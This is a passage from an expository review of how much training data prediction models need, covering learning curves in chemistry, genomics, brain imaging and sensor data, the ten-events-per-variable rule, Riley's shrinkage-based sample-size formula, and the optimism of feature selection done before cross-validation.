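The number of features is a poor guide to how much data a feature set needs. *Generalized convolutional many body distribution functional representations* (2024) introduces a description with 40 numbers per atom and compares it with the older Coulomb matrix, which is about the same size. On three collections of small molecules, the new description needed nearly 16 times less training data to reach the same accuracy. With up to about 10,000 training molecules, it also had a lower error than the best of the other descriptions, which were nearly a hundred times larger. However, in *Constant Size Molecular Descriptors For Use With Machine Learning* (2017), a description made by joining several feature sets converged more slowly than single sets, though it had a lower error. A steeper learning curve may also make little difference to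 the final result. In *Learning the energy curvature versus particle number in approximate density functionals* (2020), the description with the steepest curve performed only slightly better than three others in the end.

In genomics, the amount of data a model needs depends as much on what it predicts as on its features. *Effect of training-sample size and classification difficulty* gives learning curves for predictions from the gene activity of breast tumours. Accuracy in predicting whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors, which strongly affect gene activity, levelled off at 80 to 100 patients. Accuracy in predicting whether chemotherapy would eliminate the tumour was still rising at 220. This outcome was even harder to predict among tumours without the receptors, and increasing the sample from 25 patients to 85 brought very little improvement. Such a flat curve is hard to interpret, because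 the features may contain little information about the outcome or the sample may be too small to reveal it.

### Curves for brain scans

*Reliability and predictability of phenotype information from functional connectivity* describes typical clinical brain imaging datasets as having tens of thousands of features but tens to low hundreds of people. Most studies report correlations of only 0.1 to 0.4 between predicted and actual traits.

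Schulz, Yeo and colleagues (2020), in *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images*, measured learning curves for sample sizes from 100 to 8,000 people. They used data from UK Biobank, a British health study that had both structural and functional scans for 9,300 participants. The models assigned each person to one of ten groups defined by age and sex. One feature set had 164 measurements of brain structure, and another had 1,485 measures of how activity in different brain regions varies together. The researchers compared three linear methods, three support vector machines with curved boundaries and several neural networks. For reference, they ran the same methods on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, standard datasets of digit and clothing images.

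On the digits, logistic regression improved by about 4.4 percentage points per doubling of the data up to 1,000 images, but by only 1.2 after that. Nonlinear methods outperformed the linear ones from about 1,000 images on the digits and 4,000 on the clothing, and convolutional networks did best on both. On the 164 structural measurements, logistic regression rose from 26.0% accuracy with 100 people to 31.8% with 1,000 and 36.8% with 8,000, a steady gain of about 1.7 points per doubling. The neural networks did no better than the linear methods at any sample size, on either feature set.

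Noise may explain why the learning curves for the digits and the brain images differ. When Schulz and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to a compressed version of the digits, methods that fit curved boundaries lost some of their advantage and the learning curves stopped levelling off. With enough noise, the digit curves looked like the brain curves. Noise blurs a curved boundary between classes until a straight one separates them nearly as well.

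The method of reducing the features also mattered. The researchers cut tens of thousands of brain-volume measurements to 784 in three ways. Picking the measurements that were most informative individually gave the worst predictions. Removing the least useful ones step by step did better, and combining all the measurements in random mixtures did best. This ranking would be expected if the information is spread over many noisy, overlapping measurements, as it seems to be among genes.

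A model given a richer input can also perform better even at the smallest sample sizes. *Accurate brain age prediction with lightweight deep neural networks* compares two models that predict a person's sex from UK Biobank scans. One is a linear model with an elastic-net penalty, trained on summary measures of the brain, and the other is a compact convolutional network trained on the whole three-dimensional image.

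| Training examples (n) | Linear model, summary measures | Network, whole image |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83.0% | 90.7% |
| 1,036 | 86.2% | 97.7% |
| 4,662 | 87.8% | 98.9% |
| 9,841 | 88.4% | 99.5% |

The image has far more inputs than the summary measures, yet it gave better results even with 100 people. This comparison changes both the features and the method, but another test by Schulz and colleagues helps to separate their effects. They reduced whole structural scans to 1,024 principal components and trained a penalised logistic regression on 8,000 people. It predicted sex with 98.0% accuracy, close to the 98.9% of a leading three-dimensional network on the same people. So, at least at the larger sample sizes, most of the advantage in the table probably comes from information that the summary measures leave out, not from the network.

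Sex is easier to predict from brain scans than cognitive and mental-health traits are. In *Performance reserves in brain-imaging-based phenotype prediction*, Schulz, Bzdok and colleagues (2024) estimate that going from 1,000 participants to a million would improve accuracy on these traits three- to ninefold, but they still call the resulting accuracy "worryingly low". A million participants is far more than any existing set of brain scans includes, so the estimate at that size depends on the fitted formula.

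Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, concluded that studies linking brain measures to traits need thousands of participants to give reproducible results. Weak effects and large numbers of features both increase the sample size needed. By a standard calculation, a study that tests one brain measure at the usual 5% significance level needs about 780 people to detect a correlation of 0.1 with 80% probability. If it tests 10,000 measures and divides that level by 10,000 to account for the extra tests, it needs about 2,900.

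That calculation applies to measures tested one at a time. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) argue in a published reply, *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, that a model combining signals from many regions can give replicable results with fewer people. The two positions are compatible because the number of people needed depends mainly on how strongly the measure or the model's prediction is related to the trait.

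### More participants or better features

Researchers can measure existing features more accurately instead of recruiting more people or adding features. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025) studied this choice for functional brain scans in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*. Their features were the 87,571 correlations in activity between pairs of 419 brain regions. A longer scan makes each feature less noisy without changing the number of features.

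With 200 people scanned for 14 minutes each, the correlation between predicted and actual cognitive scores was 0.33. Increasing the sample to 700 people raised it to 0.45. Scanning the original 200 people for 58 minutes each raised it only to 0.40, even though this took more total scanning time than the 700-person sample.

Ooi and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which accuracy depends on 1/n and 1/(n × T), where n is the number of participants and T is the scan time for each. More participants reduce both terms, while longer scans reduce only the second. The second term dominates when scans are short, so up to about 20 minutes, doubling the scan time raises accuracy nearly as much as doubling the number of participants. Across 76 traits in nine datasets, the model accounted for 89% of the variation in accuracy on average.

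The best scan time also depends on cost, because each participant is expensive to recruit and test. Thirty-minute scans were the cheapest on average for a given accuracy, saving 22% compared with 10-minute scans. With a budget of $1 million, $500 per participant and $500 per hour of scanning, the best scan time was 34.5 minutes, and the budget covered about 1,270 people. If each participant cost $5,000 because the study also needed another type of scan, the best scan time was 159 minutes, and the same budget covered only about 160 people.

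The model has the questionable implication that, with enough people, short scans should eventually predict as well as long ones, because both of its terms vanish as n grows. *Comparing and scaling fMRI features for brain-behavior prediction* reports that with short scans, adding people stopped improving predictions of cognition and sex after a certain point, although predictions of age kept improving. Noise in a new patient's own features limits how well any model can predict for that patient, however many people it was trained on. In the fitted formula, noisy features raise a as well as b.

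### Curves for neural networks on sensors and photographs

Kruzel and Klein (2026), in *Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, asked how small a pilot study can be and still predict the rest of the curve. They used six datasets from motion sensors in phones and on the body, with 142 people and about 103 hours of recordings in all. A network with convolutional and recurrent layers had to recognise what the person was doing or where they carried the phone. Its input was always the same six sensor channels, so the study is about sample size alone. For each dataset, the researchers trained the network on ten sizes of training set and fitted

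accuracy = a × log(n) + b

to the first two sizes, the first three, and so on. They compared each fit with a curve fitted to the first nine.

In the tasks with more than two classes, the fit from two sizes was off by an average of 0.5% for the MotionSense dataset, 30% for PAMAP2 and 43% for MobilePos. For MobilePos, the error fell below 5% only when the fit included seven of the ten sizes. An analyst whose pilot covered only two sizes could not have known whether the fit would be accurate.

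Part of the problem is the formula, because a logarithm grows without limit and accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The MobilePos curve fitted to three sample sizes predicts 139% accuracy at the largest size, and even the curve fitted to nine slightly exceeds 100%. Viering and Loog distrust logarithmic fits for this reason, and Ooi and colleagues abandoned theirs because it would eventually predict correlations above one.

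Kruzel and Klein count training data in one-second windows, each overlapping the next by half, and report up to 350,000 windows for every dataset. But one dataset has only 1.8 hours of recordings, which would give about 13,000 windows. It contains about 324,000 sensor readings, so the reported figures are probably counts of readings. Neither count gives the number of independent examples, because windows from the same person resemble each other. Kruzel and Klein split the data by window, apparently without keeping people separate, so the curves may overstate how well the models work for new users.

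*SpiderNets* (Pegler, Steyrl and colleagues, 2025) used a much smaller dataset and followed the procedure above more closely. The dataset had 313 pictures, mostly of spiders, with average fear ratings from 0 to 100. The researchers adapted four pretrained image networks to predict the ratings and measured the error at seven sample sizes, from 50 pictures to all 313, with 15 repeats at each size. In every repeat, they retuned the networks by cross-validation within the training data.

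The two transformer networks needed an estimated 194 and 255 pictures to reach 95% of their possible improvement, and the two convolutional networks needed 392 and 439. Pretraining evidently makes such small datasets usable, but these estimates depend heavily on the formula used for the learning curve. Pegler and colleagues fitted an exponential curve, on which reaching 95% of the improvement always takes 4.3 times as much data as reaching half of it. On a power law with c = 0.5, it would take 100 times as much.

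A plateau is also specific to the training method. The best curve levelled off at an average error of about 9.8 points, but averaging the predictions of several fully retrained networks reduced the error to 9.1 on the same pictures.

### Curves that get worse with more data

All these formulas assume that error falls steadily and ever more slowly, but about 14% of the curves in Yan and colleagues' database, LCDB 1.1, break this pattern. Each curve starts at 16 training examples, increases that number by about 9% at each step and averages 25 repeats. A curve breaks the pattern if the error is higher at some size than at a smaller size, or if the curve bulges above a straight line between two of its points, so that improvement speeds up instead of slowing down. Yan and colleagues counted only violations that were statistically significant after correcting for the many pairs or triples of points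 compared.

When the features were not scaled, error rose significantly at some point on 10.4% of the curves, and 10.8% of the curves were not convex. About 7% had both problems. On 4.7% of the curves, error rose to a peak and then fell. On 7.8%, error was higher at the largest sample size than at some smaller size, which is called dipping. A few methods accounted for most of the problems.

| Method | Share of curves with a problem |
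|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 1.9% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Ridge classifier | 17.0% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine, sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |

The tests could produce up to 5% false alarms, so the figures for trees are consistent with no real problems at all.

Putting all features on the same scale helped only a little overall. Standardising them, which gives each a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, reduced the share of problem curves from 14.4% to 11.8%. Rescaling them to the range from 0 to 1 reduced it only to 14.2%. But standardising removed most of the multilayer perceptron's problem curves, and the 0-to-1 range removed nearly all of the ridge classifier's. The ridge classifier probably improved because its penalty was fixed, and a fixed penalty acts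 more strongly on features with a small range. Scaling made no difference to linear discriminant analysis, whose peak occurs where n is about equal to d, and it made the nearest-mean classifier worse.

The peak in error at n ≈ d can distort a comparison of feature sets. If the rich set has 200 features and the small set has 20, a pilot with 100 to 200 patients would test the rich set while its error is rising toward the peak and the small set well past its own peak. The extra features would appear unhelpful, even though the rich set's error would start to fall with more than about 200 patients. Methods with a well-tuned penalty avoid this problem.

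Dipping is more serious because adding data does not fix it. Loog and Viering trace it to cases where the model class does not contain the best rule and training minimises something other than the error plotted on the curve. For example, a linear classifier trained to minimise squared error can move towards a boundary with a lower squared error but more wrong diagnoses.

Irregular curves are also harder to fit. In LCDB 1.1, power laws fitted to curves that rose somewhere had a typical squared error more than ten times that of power laws fitted to curves that never rose. These errors are for the points used in the fit, and extrapolating beyond those points is harder.

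Even well-behaved curves often cross. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees in which the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with logistic regression, the simpler method, better on small samples. Yan and colleagues tested how crossing affects successive halving, a common shortcut that trains many models on a small sample, discards the worst and repeats with more data. Successive halving nearly always found the best or second-best method when the curves rarely crossed, but less often when they crossed frequently. An analyst who drops a rich feature set after a small pilot likewise risks discarding the one that would do best with more data.

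LCDB 1.1 used each method's default settings at every sample size, because retuning would have added too much computing time to the 600,000 processor hours the database already required. Tuning might remove many of the irregularities, particularly for ridge and the multilayer perceptron, but Yan and colleagues leave that to future work.

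## Sample-size rules in applied research

Medical researchers often have to choose the number of patients before they have any data to plot a learning curve. For years they relied on a rule of thumb of ten events per variable. Statisticians now have better formulas for regression models, but still have no settled method for neural networks.

### Ten events per variable

An event is a case in the smaller of the two outcome groups. The hospital has 20 events if either 20 or 80 of its 100 patients are ill, because the smaller group has 20 patients in both cases. Events per variable, or EPV, is the number of events divided by the number of weights the model estimates. Under the rule, the hospital could use two features.

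Researchers sometimes count patients instead of events. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss*, a 2026 study, planned to recruit ten patients per variable. It had 115 patients, but only 18 had the outcome, so a model with six features had about three events per variable (EPV), as the researchers acknowledged.

The rule of ten events per variable (EPV) comes largely from a 1996 simulation study of logistic regression by Peduzzi and co-workers, who reported no major problems above ten EPV. In later simulations, Vittinghoff and McCulloch (2007) found severe problems mainly between two and four EPV, but Courvoisier and co-workers (2011) found that substantial problems could remain above ten.

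van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, looked for the reason, using 465 scenarios with 10,000 simulated datasets each. Part of the disagreement came from separation, which occurs when some combination of features perfectly divides the ill from the healthy in the training data. Logistic regression can then keep improving its fit by making the weights larger, and the software stops at an arbitrary value. Earlier researchers had detected and discarded such datasets in different ways. In one scenario with an EPV of 4 and a true weight of 1.39, the average bias in the estimated weight ranged from 0.19 to 41, depending only on how van Smeden and colleagues identified separated datasets. Firth's correction, a penalty that keeps the weights finite, cut the bias to 0.01.

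Even where separation was rare, the bias did not depend on EPV alone. Larger true weights increased it, and adding healthy patients reduced it without changing the number of events. Van Smeden and colleagues called the evidence for the rule weak. Ogundimu, Altman and Collins (2016), in *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models*, reached a similar view of models that predict the time until an event, after repeatedly sampling from more than 2 million patient records.

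Riley, Ensor and colleagues point out in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* that the early simulations mostly tested how accurately a regression estimates its weights, which matters less for prediction than the error on new patients.

### Counting every candidate

When a sample-size rule depends on the number of variables, researchers must count each weight, because some features need several. A tumour grade with three levels needs two, and curved effects and interactions between features add more. Researchers must also count every candidate feature they tried, even those they later dropped.

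Features that were tested and then dropped still count as inputs, because each could have matched the outcome by chance. When the hospital tested 500 measurements that were no better than coin tosses, about 14 looked useful. A model that keeps three of those 14 has only three weights, but its measurements were chosen from 500.

Published figures for events per predictor often count only the predictors kept in the final model, not all the candidates considered. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a 2026 review, lists 20.3 events per predictor for a decision tree built from 122 events, based on the six predictors in the final tree. The researchers who built the tree started with 182 candidates, which gives 0.67 events per candidate.

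### The shrinkage criterion

*Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2019) proposes calculating the sample size for each study separately. Its main criterion limits overfitting. An overfitted model predicts risks that are too close to 0 for some patients and too close to 1 for others. Multiplying all its weights by a shrinkage factor S, a number below 1, pulls the predictions back towards the average risk. Riley and colleagues recommend enough patients for an expected S of at least 0.9. A model of one-year mortality in diabetic patients starting dialysis, built on 394 patients and 84 deaths, had an S of 0.903.

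They estimate S as

S = 1 − d/LR

where d is the number of candidate parameters, meaning the weights needed for all the candidate features. LR is twice the amount by which the features raise the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed outcomes. If all the features were irrelevant, chance alone would raise LR to about d. The ratio d/LR is therefore roughly the share of the apparent improvement that is due to chance.

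LR also determines the Cox–Snell R², a measure of how well the model fits:

Cox–Snell R² = 1 − e^(−LR/n)

For linear regression this is the ordinary R², the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains. For yes/no outcomes it cannot reach 1. Its maximum is 0.75 for a disease that affects half of all patients, 0.48 for one that affects 10% and 0.11 for one that affects 1%. The value on the training data is too high on average, so Riley and colleagues multiply it by S to estimate the value in the population. Writing R² for this corrected value, they obtain

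n = d/((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

With S = 0.9, the formula gives the following sample sizes.

| Candidate parameters (d) | Expected R² | People needed (n) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 1,698 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 3,396 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 2,194 |
| 40 | 0.19 | 1,687 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 6,166 |

If 20 extra features add no information, the study needs twice as many people. If they raise R² from 0.10 to 0.15, it needs about 2,200 people, and if they raise it to 0.19, it needs no more than before. With only 100 patients, the hospital could consider just one feature at an R² of 0.10, and only eight even at an R² of 0.50.

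No fixed number of events per variable (EPV) gives the same answers. Among the 1,698 people in the first row, there would be 170 events (8.5 per candidate parameter) if 10% had the disease and 509 (25.5 per parameter) if 30% did. In two worked examples, Riley and colleagues calculated minimums of 4.8 events per parameter for a model of Chagas disease and 23 for a model of recurrent blood clots.

Researchers have to guess R² before the study begins. They can take it from an earlier model or, failing that, assume 15% of the maximum. For a pregnancy complication that affects 5% of women, this rule gives an R² of 0.05, so a model with 30 candidate parameters needs 5,249 women. The required sample size depends heavily on the guess. *Development and internal–external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a 2026 study of coronary artery disease, correctly counts all 32 candidate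 parameters and assumes an R² of 0.15, which gives a minimum of 1,756 people. The study had 2,067 people, but an R² of 0.07 would have required about 3,950.

Researchers can misapply the formula. *Nutritional risk and cancer pain as determinants of radiotherapy-induced severe lymphocytopenia*, also from 2026, had 97 patients and reports a required minimum of 119, counting only the three features in the final model. With the stated R² of 0.10 and S of 0.9, the formula gives 255 for three features.

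Riley and colleagues add further criteria and use the largest sample size that any criterion requires. One is that the study must estimate the average risk to within 5 percentage points, which requires 385 people if half of them have the disease. Another limits the average error in the predicted risks, using a formula that van Smeden and co-workers derived from later simulations. The shrinkage criterion usually requires the largest sample.

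### What the criterion does and doesn't guarantee

A study can fail the shrinkage criterion and still benefit from extra features. Suppose a linear regression has 20 independent features and an R² of 0.10, and 20 more would raise R² to 0.15. The new features account for 5.6% of the unexplained variance, so by the break-even rule for linear regression, the larger model predicts better once the sample size exceeds 381. The shrinkage criterion requires about 2,200. With 400 patients, the model with all 40 features would predict slightly better, although its weights would need shrinking by more than a third. The shrinkage criterion makes sense if doctors will act on the predicted risks, because an overfitted model exaggerates the differences between patients.

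Meeting the criterion also does not guarantee a good model, because S is an average over many possible training sets. *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (2026) reports simulations in which the formula gave a minimum of 897 people. The measure of success was the calibration slope, which is 1 when the predicted differences in risk are the right size and below 1 when they are too large. With 897 people, the median slope was close to the target of 0.9, but the chance of a slope between 0.9 and 1.1 was only 53%. That chance fell below 40% when 40% to 60% of people had missing values.

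Newer software looks for a sample size at which a model is likely to reach its performance target. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) describes pmsims, a program that simulates training sets of many sizes, fits the chosen model to each and finds the smallest size at which 80% of the models reach the target. The user has to describe the data and say how well the model would perform with a very large sample.

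The required sample size still varies widely between programs. For a model with 10 features and a disease rate of 6.3%, pmsims gave a sample size of 3,510 people to reach a calibration slope of 0.9 with high probability, and an older simulation program, samplesizedev, gave 940. Shamsutdinova and colleagues call the two programs' results comparable, but in this case one is almost four times the other.

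Regularisation doesn't remove the need for data. A well-chosen penalty reduces the average error, but researchers have to choose it using the same small dataset. Riley and colleagues explain that when a model fits the training data very well by luck, and so most needs a strong penalty, the estimated penalty is usually too weak.

### Neural networks and other flexible methods

It isn't clear what d should be for a neural network. With 500 features, the hospital's network has 50,000 first-layer weights. At an R² of 0.10, the formula would require about 4.2 million patients if d were the number of weights, and about 42,000 if it were the number of features. Neither figure has much basis, because the derivation assumes a regression without a penalty, whereas penalties or early stopping constrain a network's weights during training.

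van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, measured the difference directly. They used records of patients with head and neck cancer, traumatic brain injury and minor head injury, with 7 to 12 features each. They copied each patient 6 to 20 times to make large artificial populations. Each of five methods in turn then supplied the probabilities from which they drew new outcomes, so that every method had a chance to be the right one. They trained all five on samples of increasing size and compared the AUROC on the training data with the AUROC on separate validation data.

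Logistic regression needed roughly 20 to 50 events per variable to bring the gap below 0.01, but up to 127 on the cancer data. Neural networks, support vector machines and random forests often had a larger gap even with more than 200 events per variable. Van der Ploeg and colleagues concluded that these methods may need more than ten times as many events as logistic regression.

For random forests, that conclusion is too harsh. Their validation AUROC was similar to logistic regression's, so the large gap mainly reflects misleading training accuracy. The evidence against neural networks is stronger, because their validation AUROC also took far more events to level off on both head-injury datasets. But the researchers mostly used default settings, and a well-tuned penalty might have reduced the difference.

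Recent sample-size estimates for flexible methods depend heavily on the performance target. In three case studies, Shamsutdinova and colleagues found that machine-learning methods needed on average 5 to 10 times as much data as logistic regression, with estimates ranging from 2,000 people to tens of thousands. Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained tuned random forests and boosted trees on samples from 13 large health datasets and measured how many cases the models needed to reach 85% of their full-data AUROC. For boosted trees on a Canadian health survey, 100 people were enough for an 80% chance of reaching that target, while Riley's method required 3,667. On a set of hospital records, the figures were 1,410 and 662,957.

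However, 85% is a low target. If the best AUROC is 0.80, a model needs only 0.68 to pass. Random guessing scores 0.50, so a model can lose 40% of the possible improvement over guessing and still pass. AUROC also measures only how well a model ranks patients, so a model can pass even if it badly exaggerates their risks, which Riley's method is designed to prevent. An earlier calculator for untuned models had a target of 97% of the best performance. Mitsakakis and colleagues report that it required 6.7 million people for a random forest on the same Canadian survey.

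The tree-based results do not carry over to neural networks, and recent guidance offers no sample-size formula for networks. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* (2025) recommends Riley's method for regression but warns that other methods often need substantially different sample sizes, which are harder to determine. *Learning from drops*, a 2026 review of cancer blood tests, adds that with many features the required size also depends on the strength of the signal, how many features carry it, the regularisation and the training algorithm. The program pmsims can simulate any model, including a network, but the user would have to know in advance the curved effects and interactions that give a network its advantage. *How to use learning curves to evaluate the sample size* avoids that problem by using a learning curve from pilot data. None of these formulas accounts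 for pretraining, which can greatly reduce the number of patients a network needs.

*PRAISE* (Achterweust, Groot Nibbelink and colleagues, 2026), a guide to using published AI models, still cites a looser rule, a minimum of 3 to 300 samples per feature, depending on the intended use. For five features, that is 15 to 1,500 patients. For linear regression with many independent features, the error formula gives an expected error about 50% above that of the best linear model at three samples per feature, 11% above at ten and 0.3% above at 300. For other methods, a given ratio doesn't correspond to a fixed excess error, and even for linear regression the ratios can't be used to tell whether the features are worth including.

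### How published models measure up

Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, examined 119 logistic regression models published in July 2020. Only nine of the studies (8%) justified their sample size. The other 92% did not, compared with 77% in a 2010 review of cancer models, *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer*. Dhiman and colleagues could calculate Riley's minimum sample size for 94 of the studies, and 69 of those (73%) fell short of it. The median requirement was 971 people with 211 events, and the median study was 75 events short.

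The studies that were too small reported almost the same accuracy as the others, with a median AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.84. That is weak evidence that their models were as good, because small samples inflate apparent accuracy. Suppose researchers train a linear regression on 200 patients, using 20 features that together have a true R² of 0.10. On the training data, the model will explain about 19% of the variance on average. On new patients, by the error formula, it will do no better than always predicting the average outcome.

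Standard corrections can remove much of this inflation, and half of the 94 studies reported a corrected AUROC. But for 21 of the 94, Dhiman and colleagues had only the AUROC on the training data. An inflated AUROC implies an inflated R², which makes the calculated minimum sample size too low, so more than 73% of the studies may have been too small.

Many studies also train their models on less data than they have, because they set some patients aside for testing. Riley and colleagues advise against this and recommend training on all the patients, then estimating the model's error by resampling. One such method is the bootstrap, which repeats the whole model-building process on random samples drawn from the same patients.

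### Selecting features before cross-validation

Cross-validation also overstates accuracy if researchers use data from all the patients to select the features beforehand, because every test patient has then influenced which features were selected.

The hospital's coin tosses show how large the error can be. Suppose the hospital picks the 14 or so measurements that agreed with the diagnosis in at least 60 of its 100 patients, and predicts by majority vote. Each measurement agrees with the diagnosis about 61% of the time, even in the test groups, because the hospital chose it using those same patients. The vote would appear to be right for about 80% of patients in cross-validation, but it would be right for 50% of new patients.

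Kuncheva and Rodríguez (2018), in *On feature selection protocols for very low-sample-size data*, tested the effect on 24 datasets with 256 to 22,283 features. They trained on ten cases per class and measured true accuracy on the rest. They compared selection before cross-validation with selection inside it, using three selection methods and five classifiers. The table gives results for one selection method, averaged over the classifiers and ten random splits.

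| Dataset | Features | Training cases | Selection before cross-validation | Selection inside each fold | Accuracy on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMK_CAN_187 | 19,993 | 20 | 86.8% | 60.3% | 54.0% |
| Arcene | 10,000 | 20 | 84.3% | 51.3% | 54.7% |
| Leukemia | 7,070 | 20 | 96.2% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Colon | 2,000 | 20 | 86.1% | 65.8% | 62.6% |
| COIL20 | 1,024 | 200 | 84.1% | 83.0% | 85.0% |

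Across all 24 datasets, selecting the features first overstated accuracy by an average of 14.7 percentage points. On one dataset, it made a classifier that was barely better than guessing look 87% accurate. The overstatement was at most 2 points on six datasets, all of which had at least ten classes and therefore at least 100 training cases. Kuncheva and Rodríguez also repeated Reunanen's experiment on the sonar data and found that the gap between estimated and actual accuracy widened sharply as they cut the training set from 104 cases to 42 and then 21.

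The remedy is to repeat the selection in each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training patients. The selected features may differ between rounds, so the average accuracy across rounds is an estimate for the whole procedure. For the final model, the hospital runs the selection once more on all its patients.

With this procedure, the estimates were slightly low, by an average of 1.9 points across the 24 datasets. One reason is that the model in each fold trains on fewer cases than the final model. Leaving out one patient also puts that patient's class in the minority, which probably pushes a weak classifier towards the wrong answer.

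The number of features also needs to be chosen using only the training patients. For the selection methods that only rank features, Kuncheva and Rodríguez tried many set sizes and, in one version, reported the highest cross-validated accuracy. With one of these methods, selecting features inside the folds reduced the average overstatement of accuracy from 17.8 points to 7.9. Some overstatement remained because the best of many noisy estimates is usually too high. To avoid this, the hospital can run a second cross-validation within each fold's training patients and use it to choose the number of features, the penalty and any other settings.
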